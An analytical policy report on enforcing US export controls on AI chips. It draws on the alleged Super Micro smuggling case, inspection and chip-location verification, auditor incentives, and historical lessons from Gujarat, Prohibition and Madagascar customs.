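Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court first set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. In June, Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) reported that it had moved to March 2027. The most recent report, by EconoTimes in December, says Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial has probably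 been delayed again.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. In August it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Shareholders suing the company allege that it deliberately broke the rules.

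### Where each check failed

| Check | How the defendants allegedly got past it | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang took steps to get them lifted | A rule that sales executives cannot lift a hold |
| Proof of storage capacity | False leases | Asking the landlord and the electricity supplier directly |
| Choice of auditor | Chang arranged a "friendly" one | An outsider who assigns the auditor |
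| August 2025 count | Dummies; photos and videos from Sun | Powering on servers that the auditor picks, and reading each chip's identity |
| December 2025 Commerce inspection | Relabelled dummies; Sun posing as a legal assistant | The same test, at short notice, plus a call to the law firm |

The capacity check was the easiest of these. Running the roughly 8,900 servers that $2.5 billion could buy would take about 115 megawatts, including cooling. Few buildings in South-East Asia have that much power, and a landlord or utility could have confirmed within a day whether Company-1 had rented one of them.

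Even if all 2,107 servers counted had been real, they would have been less than a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Some orders may have come after August, and the audit may have covered only some of the company's warehouses, but an auditor with the full sales ledger would have asked where the rest were.

Super Micro as a whole had good reason to want an honest audit. Its share price fell $10.26, or 33%, when the indictment became public, according to the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System. With almost 599 million shares outstanding, shareholders lost about $6.1 billion, more than twice the value of everything Company-1 had bought. But an executive responsible for business development gains from each sale and bears only a small part of such a loss, unless he owns much of the company. The compliance team's holds could therefore work only if the team had the power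 to refuse a co-founder.

### Reading the chip instead of the label

An inspector first needs a list of the servers that should be on site. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show how much an exporter has shipped to a buyer in total, but not what the buyer still has. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require them, along with half-yearly reports, from data centres in its "validated end user" programme. The list should come from the server builder's shipping records, because a buyer that has sold 500 servers can leave them off its own list.

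The inspector must then confirm that each machine is a real server and is the one on the list. Labels alone can't prove either. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the labels for tampering, testing whether the equipment works and, as the stronger test, using cryptographic attestation. Modern AI chips contain a unique secret key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy can't produce a signature, and a different genuine chip produces the wrong one. The number is new each time, so a recorded answer won't work.

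A smuggler could still try to cheat by having a machine in the warehouse pass the random number over the internet to the genuine chip in China and send back its answer. Inspectors can make this much harder by unplugging the network cables and connecting their own computer directly to the server.

Many warehouses can't power even a few boxed servers at full load, but a server only has to start up to identify its chips, which takes much less power. The inspector could also bring a generator or have the chosen units moved to a test room. Buyers will object that opening sealed boxes is inconvenient, so the sales contract should grant the right to open any box, and a refusal should count as a missing server. Without such a term, a seller can only stop selling to the buyer, as Jensen Huang says Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

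Inspectors also need to check the identities of the people present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance and that inspectors verify them on arrival. If someone claims to work for a law firm, the inspector should find the firm's telephone number independently and call it, because a number supplied by that person may lead to a second impostor.

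Advance notice helps smugglers stage an inspection. The dummies in December needed only an evening's work because they already existed, but building 2,107 of them must have taken weeks. If inspectors arrive within a day of announcing a visit, a smuggler has to keep a full set of dummies ready at all times. Smugglers can still afford this, because at an assumed $1,000 per replica, 2,107 dummies would cost about $2.1 million, while the real servers would have cost about $590 million. Short notice therefore has to be combined with a test that dummies can't pass.

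### How many servers to check

An inspector with an hour can't start up 2,107 servers, but a random sample will do if the test is good. Let m be the share of servers that are missing and n the number that the inspector checks. Each check has a probability of 1 − m of landing on a server that is there, so the probability of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of servers are missing, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. The same confidence takes only five checks if half are missing, and 299 if 1% are. These numbers are about the same for 200,000 servers as for 2,000. At 15 minutes each, 59 checks take two inspectors about a day.

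Small thefts, such as the six servers' worth of chips that Nvidia's Tim Teter might not have found suspicious, are much harder to find by sampling. An inspector would have to check about 830 of 2,107 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six missing ones. Sampling is good for finding large-scale diversion, but a full electronic inventory is better for finding small losses.

The formula also assumes that the inspector notices when a server is missing. Suppose that the test recognises a dummy only with probability q. If each test is independent, the chance of finding at least one dummy becomes:

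1 − (1 − mq)ⁿ

In the August 2025 count, nearly everything the auditors saw was allegedly fake, so m was close to 1. A single working test (q = 1) would have exposed the scheme. But someone who only reads labels has a q near zero when the labels are well made, so no sample size helps, and counting all 2,107 dummies revealed no more than counting one.

If each check of a dummy has a 2% chance of exposing it (q = 2%), the formula gives a 70% chance that 59 checks expose at least one. That is far too optimistic if the same workshop made all the dummies, because an inspector who notices nothing odd about the first will probably notice nothing odd about the other 58. Running one test that dummies can't pass is better than adding more weak checks. If the inspector has been bribed, q is zero however good the equipment is.

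The sample must also be random and outside the buyer's influence. A buyer with 200 genuine servers can put them near the door and steer the inspector towards them. The inspector should instead draw serial numbers from the builder's list on arrival. If the buyer learns the numbers a day early and the inspector only powers the machines on, 59 genuine servers relabelled with those numbers will pass. They would fail if the inspector also read each chip's identity.

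A passed inspection is evidence only of where the servers were that day. A smuggler may prefer to ship them just afterwards, when the next visit is months away. Repeat visits at random intervals make this riskier, and timing-based location checks could cover the gaps between visits.

### Checking by video and by post

Video inspections save travel and staff time, so BIS or an auditor could do far more of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds. In one, fixed cameras watch the servers. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives live instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. They rate both kinds as moderately effective and physical inspections as highly effective.

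They are most worried that someone will replace the live picture with a synthetic one. Their safeguards include an encrypted connection that the auditor controls, cameras with a built-in identity certificate, and cameras placed so that each is in view of another. They also propose combining cameras with laser scanners, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

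These precautions address fake video, but the Super Micro dummies were real objects that would have looked much the same on an authentic live feed as in Sun's photos. A video inspector therefore also has to obtain identification from the chips themselves. Relaying the signal is easier than during a physical visit because the inspector can't personally unplug the network cables.

Avellar and Grunewald's more unusual idea is to have owners send in individual chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established carrier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chips are genuine and return them. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime.

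They argue that this would add little to the number of chips that data centres already replace. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 2,107 servers (16,856 chips) would replace 76 chips a year. Recalling 59 more would increase removals by about three-quarters, which is not a small addition for an operator of this size, though 59 chips a year is still a light burden. For an operator ten times larger, recalling 59 would increase removals by less than a tenth.

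A recall exposes empty boxes and dummies, provided the embassy can recognise a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number. It is weaker against a smuggler who can get a chip back in time. A courier could fly one from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in hand luggage within a day and post it from there. Retrieving 59 chips from running servers in several Chinese data centres, whose owners paid a great deal for them, would be much harder. BIS should therefore recall many chips at once. It would also need secure storage and trained staff at each embassy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

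Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Chip inspectors have an advantage because a few known factories make all the restricted chips and can list them. Inspectors can detect that servers have been moved from Malaysia to China by noticing that they are missing from Malaysia, without having to find them in China. This works only if someone has tracked the chips' serial numbers through every resale.

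### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A better test of the chips doesn't help if the auditor wants the buyer to pass. The auditor may have taken a bribe, but an auditor who depends on the buyer for next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if neither side mentions it.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run together with the regulator.

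They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new arrangement and left the rest as they were. The new arrangement made several changes together:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose;
- a central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found;
- independent technical staff returned to a random selection of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements;
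- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched these repeat checks.

The researchers also had independent staff repeat measurements at factories under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers that would pass.

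Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

Because the factories were assigned at random, the new arrangement almost certainly caused these improvements. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, for example, might get a much smaller effect.

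A pollution audit can be repeated a few weeks later because the factory's chimney will still be there, but servers can be moved. If a second inspector finds 300 servers missing, the first may have lied or the buyer may have moved them since. The repeat visit therefore has to follow within a day or two. Alternatively, the auditor can submit each chip's signed, dated answer to a test. An auditor can't forge a chip's signature, so one who has taken a bribe would have to skip the test, which would be obvious from the file, or help the buyer relay the signal.

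The money at stake is also much larger. At the 50% premium of July 2025, the price gap on 2,107 servers was about $300 million, so a smuggler could offer an auditor $3 million and give up only 1% of the gap. Suppose independent staff repeat one audit in five and always expose a false report. Under the honesty condition, the auditor must then stand to lose four times the bribe, or $12 million. A large audit firm might lose that much business if it lost its licence to audit, but the employee it sends to the warehouse would lose less. Sending two people from different firms helps, because the smuggler has to bribe both, and either may report the offer.

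### Accredited export auditors

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private firms to check compliance with export controls. No such system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald build on this proposal and would let accredited auditors do almost every task their own paper proposes, including tracing documents, visiting data centres, directing video inspections and reviewing exporters' checks on their customers. They see auditors as a way to enforce the rules on far more chips than a small agency could check itself.

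Inspection by a specialised firm accredited by BIS would probably be an improvement on the August 2025 audit, in which the seller's staff checked the seller's customer. A specialised firm could afford the equipment and training to read chips' identities, and would see many warehouses a year. BIS could also withdraw the firm's accreditation, which is easier than proving in court that an auditor took a bribe.

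But Gujarat's auditors had official certification too, and most of the violations never appeared in their reports. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little about competent ones whose customers want a favourable result. A market could make this worse, because exporters would learn which accredited firms ask the fewest questions and send them more work. The independent laboratories that must test H200 shipments could face the same pressure, because a laboratory that the exporter chooses and pays has an interest in getting the next order.

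Whether the proposal works depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under a version of the Gujarat design, exporters would pay a levy on each server into a central pool, and BIS would draw the auditor at random and pay a fixed fee from the pool. A 0.1% levy would add $281 to the price of a $281,000 server and raise about $590,000 on 2,107 servers, enough for 11 inspections at an assumed $50,000 each. BIS or a second firm would then repeat some of the audits, and the auditors would not know in advance which ones.

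Exporters could still fairly object to paying for an auditor they had not chosen, who would see their customers' buildings and equipment. The auditor would have to keep these details confidential and could not do other work for the exporter, the buyer or their competitors. That restriction could leave few qualified firms. With only three, random assignment would send the same auditor to a buyer about a third of the time, often enough for them to get to know each other. BIS could begin with the largest buyers in the riskiest countries, where a few teams could cover much of the trade, and accredit more firms as the work grows.

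An American agency can't authorise a private auditor to enter a warehouse abroad. In Malaysia, for example, the right of entry has to come from the sales contract or from the Malaysian government. The contract binds only the buyer who signed it, unless each later buyer accepts the same term. Malaysia could grant wider access, but it might insist on sending its own officials, who would know about the visit in advance.

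## Having chips report their own location

Location verification uses the travel time of signed messages to establish roughly where a chip is, so a small team could check thousands of chips a day without entering a warehouse.

### Timing a signed reply

The check relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark server tests the chip's identity as an inspector would, by sending a random number, called a challenge, which the chip signs with its built-in key. The server times the exchange, multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of light, and halves the result because the signal travels both ways.

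The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light in a vacuum travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a server within that time is at most 1,500 km away. If the signal went by fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km, because light is about a third slower in glass. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and a signal would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip even in a vacuum. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen or anywhere else on the Chinese mainland.

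Real signals take longer than this because cables follow indirect routes, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays raise the calculated limit, so a chip in Malaysia may look as if it could be in China. They can't make a chip in China look as if it must be in Malaysia, because no signal can arrive sooner than light would.

The server can repeat the measurement a hundred times and keep the fastest reply, since it contains the least added delay. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a 40-millisecond reply to Kuala Lumpur could come from a chip in either Malaysia or Shenzhen. The owner would then have to produce a faster reply or accept an inspection.

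The fibre limit is less safe than the vacuum limit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with access to unusually fast connections could shorten the reply times and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A verifier who uses the vacuum limit gives up some precision but doesn't have to guess the signal's route. Precision matters most near the border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule China out, and a chip that takes 5 milliseconds to sign could never reply that fast.

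### Fleet Intelligence

The technology is cheap but has had little public testing. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they cite no test in which people tried to cheat it. They estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about the price gap on five B300 servers in November 2026.

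Accounts differ on what Nvidia told Congress about locating its chips. Former congressional staff told Semafor that in 2025 the company said this would take entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof, according to Freedom Bunker. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment on his account, which Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review.

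In December 2025, Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that it presented as an optional service for monitoring the health of AI chips. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data such as temperature, power use and performance to Nvidia's cloud service. Before the release, an Nvidia official said the software would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

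The software has been generally available since May 2026. It works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But the cryptographic check of a chip's identity covers only the two newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For an H200, an auditor would apparently have to trust software on the customer's own server.

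On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, roughly a ninth of the number the Commerce Department approved for Chinese companies in six months.

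TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify location during an audit. Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement does not cover resellers and computer dealers, who handle the chips before any cloud company does.

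### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of tracking for all exported advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 and members of both parties sponsored a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

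*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department one year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

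The bill doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. Avellar and Grunewald quote it as requiring "mechanisms that implement location verification", but the committee's text also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, and Infobae reports that sworn statements by companies would count too. Commerce would choose among these options. If it chose audits or statements, smugglers could keep bribing auditors and using false papers. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Cost would be a poor reason to choose audits or statements, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that signals from the chips were the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

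The bill is close to passing. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Eastland reported a day later in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the package. Her summary of the measure refers to "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so Commerce could apparently still choose between the two.

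### The new insiders

Location verification makes some kinds of bribery useless because it doesn't rely on labels, leases or photographs. The chip itself must sign a cryptographic challenge. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have done this, and a friendly auditor could not have done it for them.

But the companies being inspected would still run the inspection, as with Gujarat's old pollution audits. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers install the software and operate the landmark servers, and have exporters or customers start the measurements when BIS asks. All of these companies profit from selling or using the chips.

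Nvidia's record is a reason for caution about letting it run the landmark servers alone, because it would then decide which chips were missing while having an interest in the answer. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times examination that appears in The Business Times, reports that Nvidia at times flouted its own block list. Shipping records show that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips in the eight months after a meeting that Jensen Huang had scheduled with its chairwoman for July 2025, although Nvidia says it had cut the company off by then. The newspaper also counted only about three dozen trade compliance staff among Nvidia's 42,000 employees, and reported that Taiwanese authorities had charged a group including an Nvidia employee with smuggling.

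| Insider | What a corrupt one could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the chip records | Vouch for a false identity | Several organisations must approve each change |
| Operator of a landmark server | Report a false reply time | Require fast replies to several independent servers |
| Keeper of the list of approved sites | Change a site or mark a chip as scrapped | Log every change publicly; collect scrapped chips |
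| Analyst who answers alerts | Dismiss a real alert as a network fault | A second organisation rechecks a random sample |

These insiders, like the staff at a chokepoint, are few but valuable to a smuggler. At the lowest December estimate, the price gap is $1.8 million per server. Someone smuggling 1,000 servers could offer an analyst 1% of the total gap, or $18 million. Under the honesty condition, the analyst must stand to lose $162 million if the chance of detection is 0.1, or $2 million if it is 0.9.

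One corrupt server operator could make a distant chip appear nearby, because an honest server's slower reading can't disprove a false fast one. If the corrupt server reports 4 milliseconds and the honest one reports 40, the honest reading could simply include more delay. The rule should therefore require fast replies to, for instance, three of five nearby servers run by different operators. If a smuggler has a 5% chance of corrupting each operator, the chance of corrupting at least three is about 0.1%. This assumes the operators are independent, so they shouldn't share software, staff or a parent company.

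Nobody should keep a copy of a chip's secret key after manufacture. The maker also has a master key for certifying that chips are genuine, and it can split control of that key so that no employee can use it alone. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, already requires at least three of seven outside volunteers to take part before anyone can use its master key.

The operators could publish a log containing a coded fingerprint of every measurement, list change and dismissed alert, with the entries linked so that nobody could alter an old one unnoticed. Web browsers already use similar logs to expose false website certificates. The fingerprints would not reveal where a customer keeps its chips, but an inspector with the full records could check those records against them. The log could not correct a reading that was already false when it was entered.

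The analyst's job needs the most attention because it involves judgement. If 100,000 chips report daily and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, the analyst gets 100 false alarms a day and can hide a real one among them. Secret test alerts would catch a lazy analyst, but a bribed one knows which serial numbers to ignore and can handle every test correctly. Rechecking dismissed alerts works better. If an analyst has dismissed fifty real alerts and independent staff ask for a new reply in one dismissed case out of twenty, there is a 92% chance that they recheck at least one of the fifty.

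### Chips that never answer

The system can't locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so Avellar and Grunewald expect it to miss diversion in transit or from a warehouse. A rule could give buyers 60 days after delivery to connect each server, after which inspectors would physically check any servers that hadn't reported their location. But most of the servers could be gone by then, since the largest shipments alleged in the Super Micro case took only a few weeks.

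A smuggled chip also works if it never contacts a landmark server, and Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would not give anyone the power to switch the chip off. The verifier therefore needs a full list of exported chips and has to treat a chip's continued failure to report as a warning. An owner who says that the missing chips have broken should have to hand them in. Normally fewer than one chip in 200 needs replacing each year, so a company that reports a tenth of its chips as broken should get an immediate visit.

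Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip, since a forbidden user can rent it remotely while it stays in Malaysia.

### Privacy, security and lost sales

A location check needs only a signed random number and its travel time, which contain nothing about the customer's data or models. Customers still have reason to worry about privacy, because Fleet Intelligence collects much more, and its figures on power use could show Nvidia how busy a competitor's or customer's machines are. Converge Digest notes that the program is open source, so customers can inspect what it sends. A separate export control program that sends only the signed replies would address the worry better, and sharing health data could remain optional.

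Nvidia has argued that extra controls on its chips would create security flaws. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that the company rejected kill switches in an August 2025 statement, saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That is a strong argument against hidden controls, but a location check can be public and doesn't require the ability to control the chip. TRT World reports that, according to security specialists, such a check can be built without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality. Any program added to a server can still contain bugs, so outsiders should test the check before a government requires it.

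How easily location checks can be spoofed depends on who is trying. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, non-state groups and states, and argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, rather than perfectly tamper-proof. A reseller may find spoofing too difficult to be worth the risk, but a foreign intelligence service might manage it, which is a reason to keep physical inspections for the most sensitive buyers.

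China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this and says that customers choose whether to install the software and that it is not a kill switch, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Foreign neoclouds will no longer have that choice. China also has some reason to fear later versions. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips verify a licence before they can operate, Infobae reports, which could let the American government disable chips abroad. Locating a chip doesn't require the power to disable it, and a law could explicitly rule out that power.

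Foreign buyers may also prefer chips without American tracking. A former congressman argues this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026 and the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the bill's mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

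Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence, so it is hard to defend calling location reporting infeasible, though it is still fair to call it untested. The satellite rules restricted sales, a much heavier burden than a free program that confirms a machine's location. Huawei's growth in China, where American law bars Nvidia's best chips, is weak evidence that a Malaysian or French company would switch suppliers over a location check. Some governments may still refuse to let an American company track their data centres. They would be more likely to accept landmark servers that their own agencies help to run, and this arrangement would also make it harder for any one insider to corrupt the system.

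## Keeping licensing and inspection officials honest

Even if chips report their own location, officials still approve licences, choose which warehouses to inspect and decide whether a missing server matters, and smugglers can try to bribe them. The best-known case of enforcers taking bribes on a large scale is American alcohol Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933.

### The men who enforced Prohibition

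Prohibition banned alcoholic drinks, but industry and medicine could still use alcohol under permits. A new federal service issued the permits and pursued bootleggers. President Hoover later had the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement study the results. It published its findings in the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), usually called the Wickersham report after the commission's chairman.

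The Prohibition service was badly staffed at first. The Wickersham Commission's chapter *History of Prohibition Enforcement Before the Bureau of Prohibition Act 1927* describes how the law let superiors appoint agents outside the civil service rules, on salaries "too low to be attractive". Of the 943 agents in July 1920, 839 earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. Their bosses changed often, with 184 men holding the 48 state director posts between 1921 and 1925. Congress brought the service under civil service rules in 1927. Existing staff had to take an examination, and 59% of those who took it failed.

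The table uses the Wickersham Commission's figures for selected years. Turnover counts only posts that someone left and someone else filled.

| Year to June | Staff at year end | Dismissed for cause | Share of staff | Turnover among enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5% | 96% |
| 1923 | 3,288 | 197 | 6.0% | 48% |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 182 | 5.1% | 24% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9% | 38% |
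| 1928 | 3,846 | 197 | 5.1% | 34% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9% | 23% |

By mid-1930 the service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, or about one in eleven. The grounds included theft, forgery and breaking the liquor law as well as bribery, and the commission warned that it could not tell what proportion of the offences had come to light. By early 1926 the service had removed 875 employees for cause, but only 148 had been convicted of a crime, some of them for drunkenness.

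High turnover also weakened the main deterrent in the honesty condition, which is the future pay an official loses if dismissed. Enforcement turnover averaged about 40% a year, so an agent could expect to stay roughly two and a half years. If the job paid $500 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, dismissal would cost him about $1,250, compared with $10,000 for someone expecting a twenty-year career.

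The share of staff dismissed fell by more than half after 1928, when the examination had removed many of the original agents and new ones started at $2,300. The commission thought the civil service rules had improved the service. They probably had, but their effect can't be separated from that of the pay. Fewer dismissals could also mean that supervisors were catching fewer offenders.

### What the corruption did to the ban

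The permit system was the part of Prohibition most like export licensing, because it covered a legal good that could go to forbidden users. Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcement, told senators in 1926 that diverted industrial alcohol was the main source of bootleg liquor. He expected a border force of 1,500 or 1,600 men to stop the smuggling but hardly change the total supply. The Wickersham Commission later described "flagrant corruption" in the diversion of industrial alcohol and reported that bribery had reached services once above suspicion.

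Corruption doesn't explain every failure of enforcement. In Virginia, witnesses agreed that the federal administrator was unusually efficient and determined, and state officers worked closely with him. Yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years, and the amount of liquor in circulation kept growing. Even honest agents faced many small producers and willing customers.

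*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, because there were no sales figures for illegal alcohol. It finds that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years. Drinking was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition.

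Economists and historians disagree about how Prohibition affected drinking. Miron (1999) concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that the ban had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. One possible explanation he gives is that bootleggers could evade the law so cheaply that prices hardly rose. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues instead that Prohibition kept drinking down long after repeal. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how much Americans would have drunk without the ban, and the Depression was cutting their incomes during the ban's last years.

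Prohibition is good evidence that badly paid, short-term agents will take bribes when a large illegal trade surrounds them. Drinking probably still fell, at least at first, so Prohibition is poor evidence that a ban with corrupt enforcers achieves nothing. The Wickersham Commission found that enforcement wasn't working, but a majority of its members still opposed repeal. It also proposed price as a fair measure of enforcement, and noted that people with money could buy good whisky almost everywhere at prices that were "not extravagant". By that measure the chip controls were doing much better in late 2026, when sellers in China were asking several times the American price for a B300 server.

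### Catching collusion in Madagascar

Dismissals reveal only the officials who were caught, but economists working with Madagascar's customs service found a way to detect collusion without a confession or a seized payment.

Under the official rules at Madagascar's main port, import declarations are assigned to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) looked for departures from this rule. According to VoxDev's summary, the method was to find inspectors and customs brokers (the agents who file declarations for importers) who were paired more often than random assignment would produce.

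Suppose one broker files 200 declarations, and each is assigned by random draw to one of ten inspectors, all equally likely to be chosen. Each inspector should get about 20. If one inspector gets 50, someone has almost certainly interfered with the draw, because the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 100 million.

Steering declarations to particular inspectors doesn't prove corruption by itself, since a manager might send difficult cargo to a specialist. But a specialist should find more fraud in risky cargo. In Madagascar, the steered declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors who received them were less likely to report fraud and cleared the goods faster. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three facts.

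Chalendard and colleagues estimated that the lost revenue was about 3% of all taxes collected, and that a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of it. An earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), estimated that the steered declarations should have yielded 27% more tax. If both figures are right, these declarations supplied roughly a ninth of the revenue, so investigators could have concentrated on a small part of the port's business.

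Customs then had an outside party assign the inspectors. This disrupted the old scheme, but insiders found a new way to manipulate the process and the corruption resumed. The researchers detected its return with the same statistical method.

A second study in Madagascar, *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020), found that giving customs inspectors outside advice on the true value of risky shipments raised fraud findings by 21.7 percentage points and tax collection by 5.2 points. It concluded that corruption seemed to limit the benefit. Similarly, a server builder's shipping records would probably help an honest inspector find more missing servers, but not a bribed inspector who already knows they are missing.

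### Evasion that moves elsewhere

Stricter inspection can also reduce the type of evasion it targets without reducing evasion overall. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a customs reform in the Philippines that cracked down on one method of avoiding import duties. The stricter checks covered shipments from only some countries, so he could use shipments from the others as a comparison group to help separate the reform's effect from changes that affected all trade.

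Importers used the targeted method less, but many switched to another. Yang found no statistically significant change in total duty avoidance, though a modest reduction could have gone undetected. A customs chief who looked only at the targeted method would have reported that the reform succeeded.

The switching was greater for products with higher tariffs, where importers gain more from evasion. For the same reason, smugglers of B300 servers will probably go to more trouble to find a new route than smugglers of older chips. BIS's November 2026 rule covers five countries, so some of the trade may already be moving to others. One defence is to reserve a share of inspections, perhaps one in five, for places chosen at random outside those five countries.

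Inspection programmes can still work. A second paper by Yang, *Integrity for Hire* (2008), examines developing countries that hired private firms to inspect imports before shipment. Their revenue from import duties rose sharply, while the growth of their other taxes hardly changed, so a general improvement in tax collection probably doesn't explain the rise. However, governments chose when to start these programmes, so the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial.

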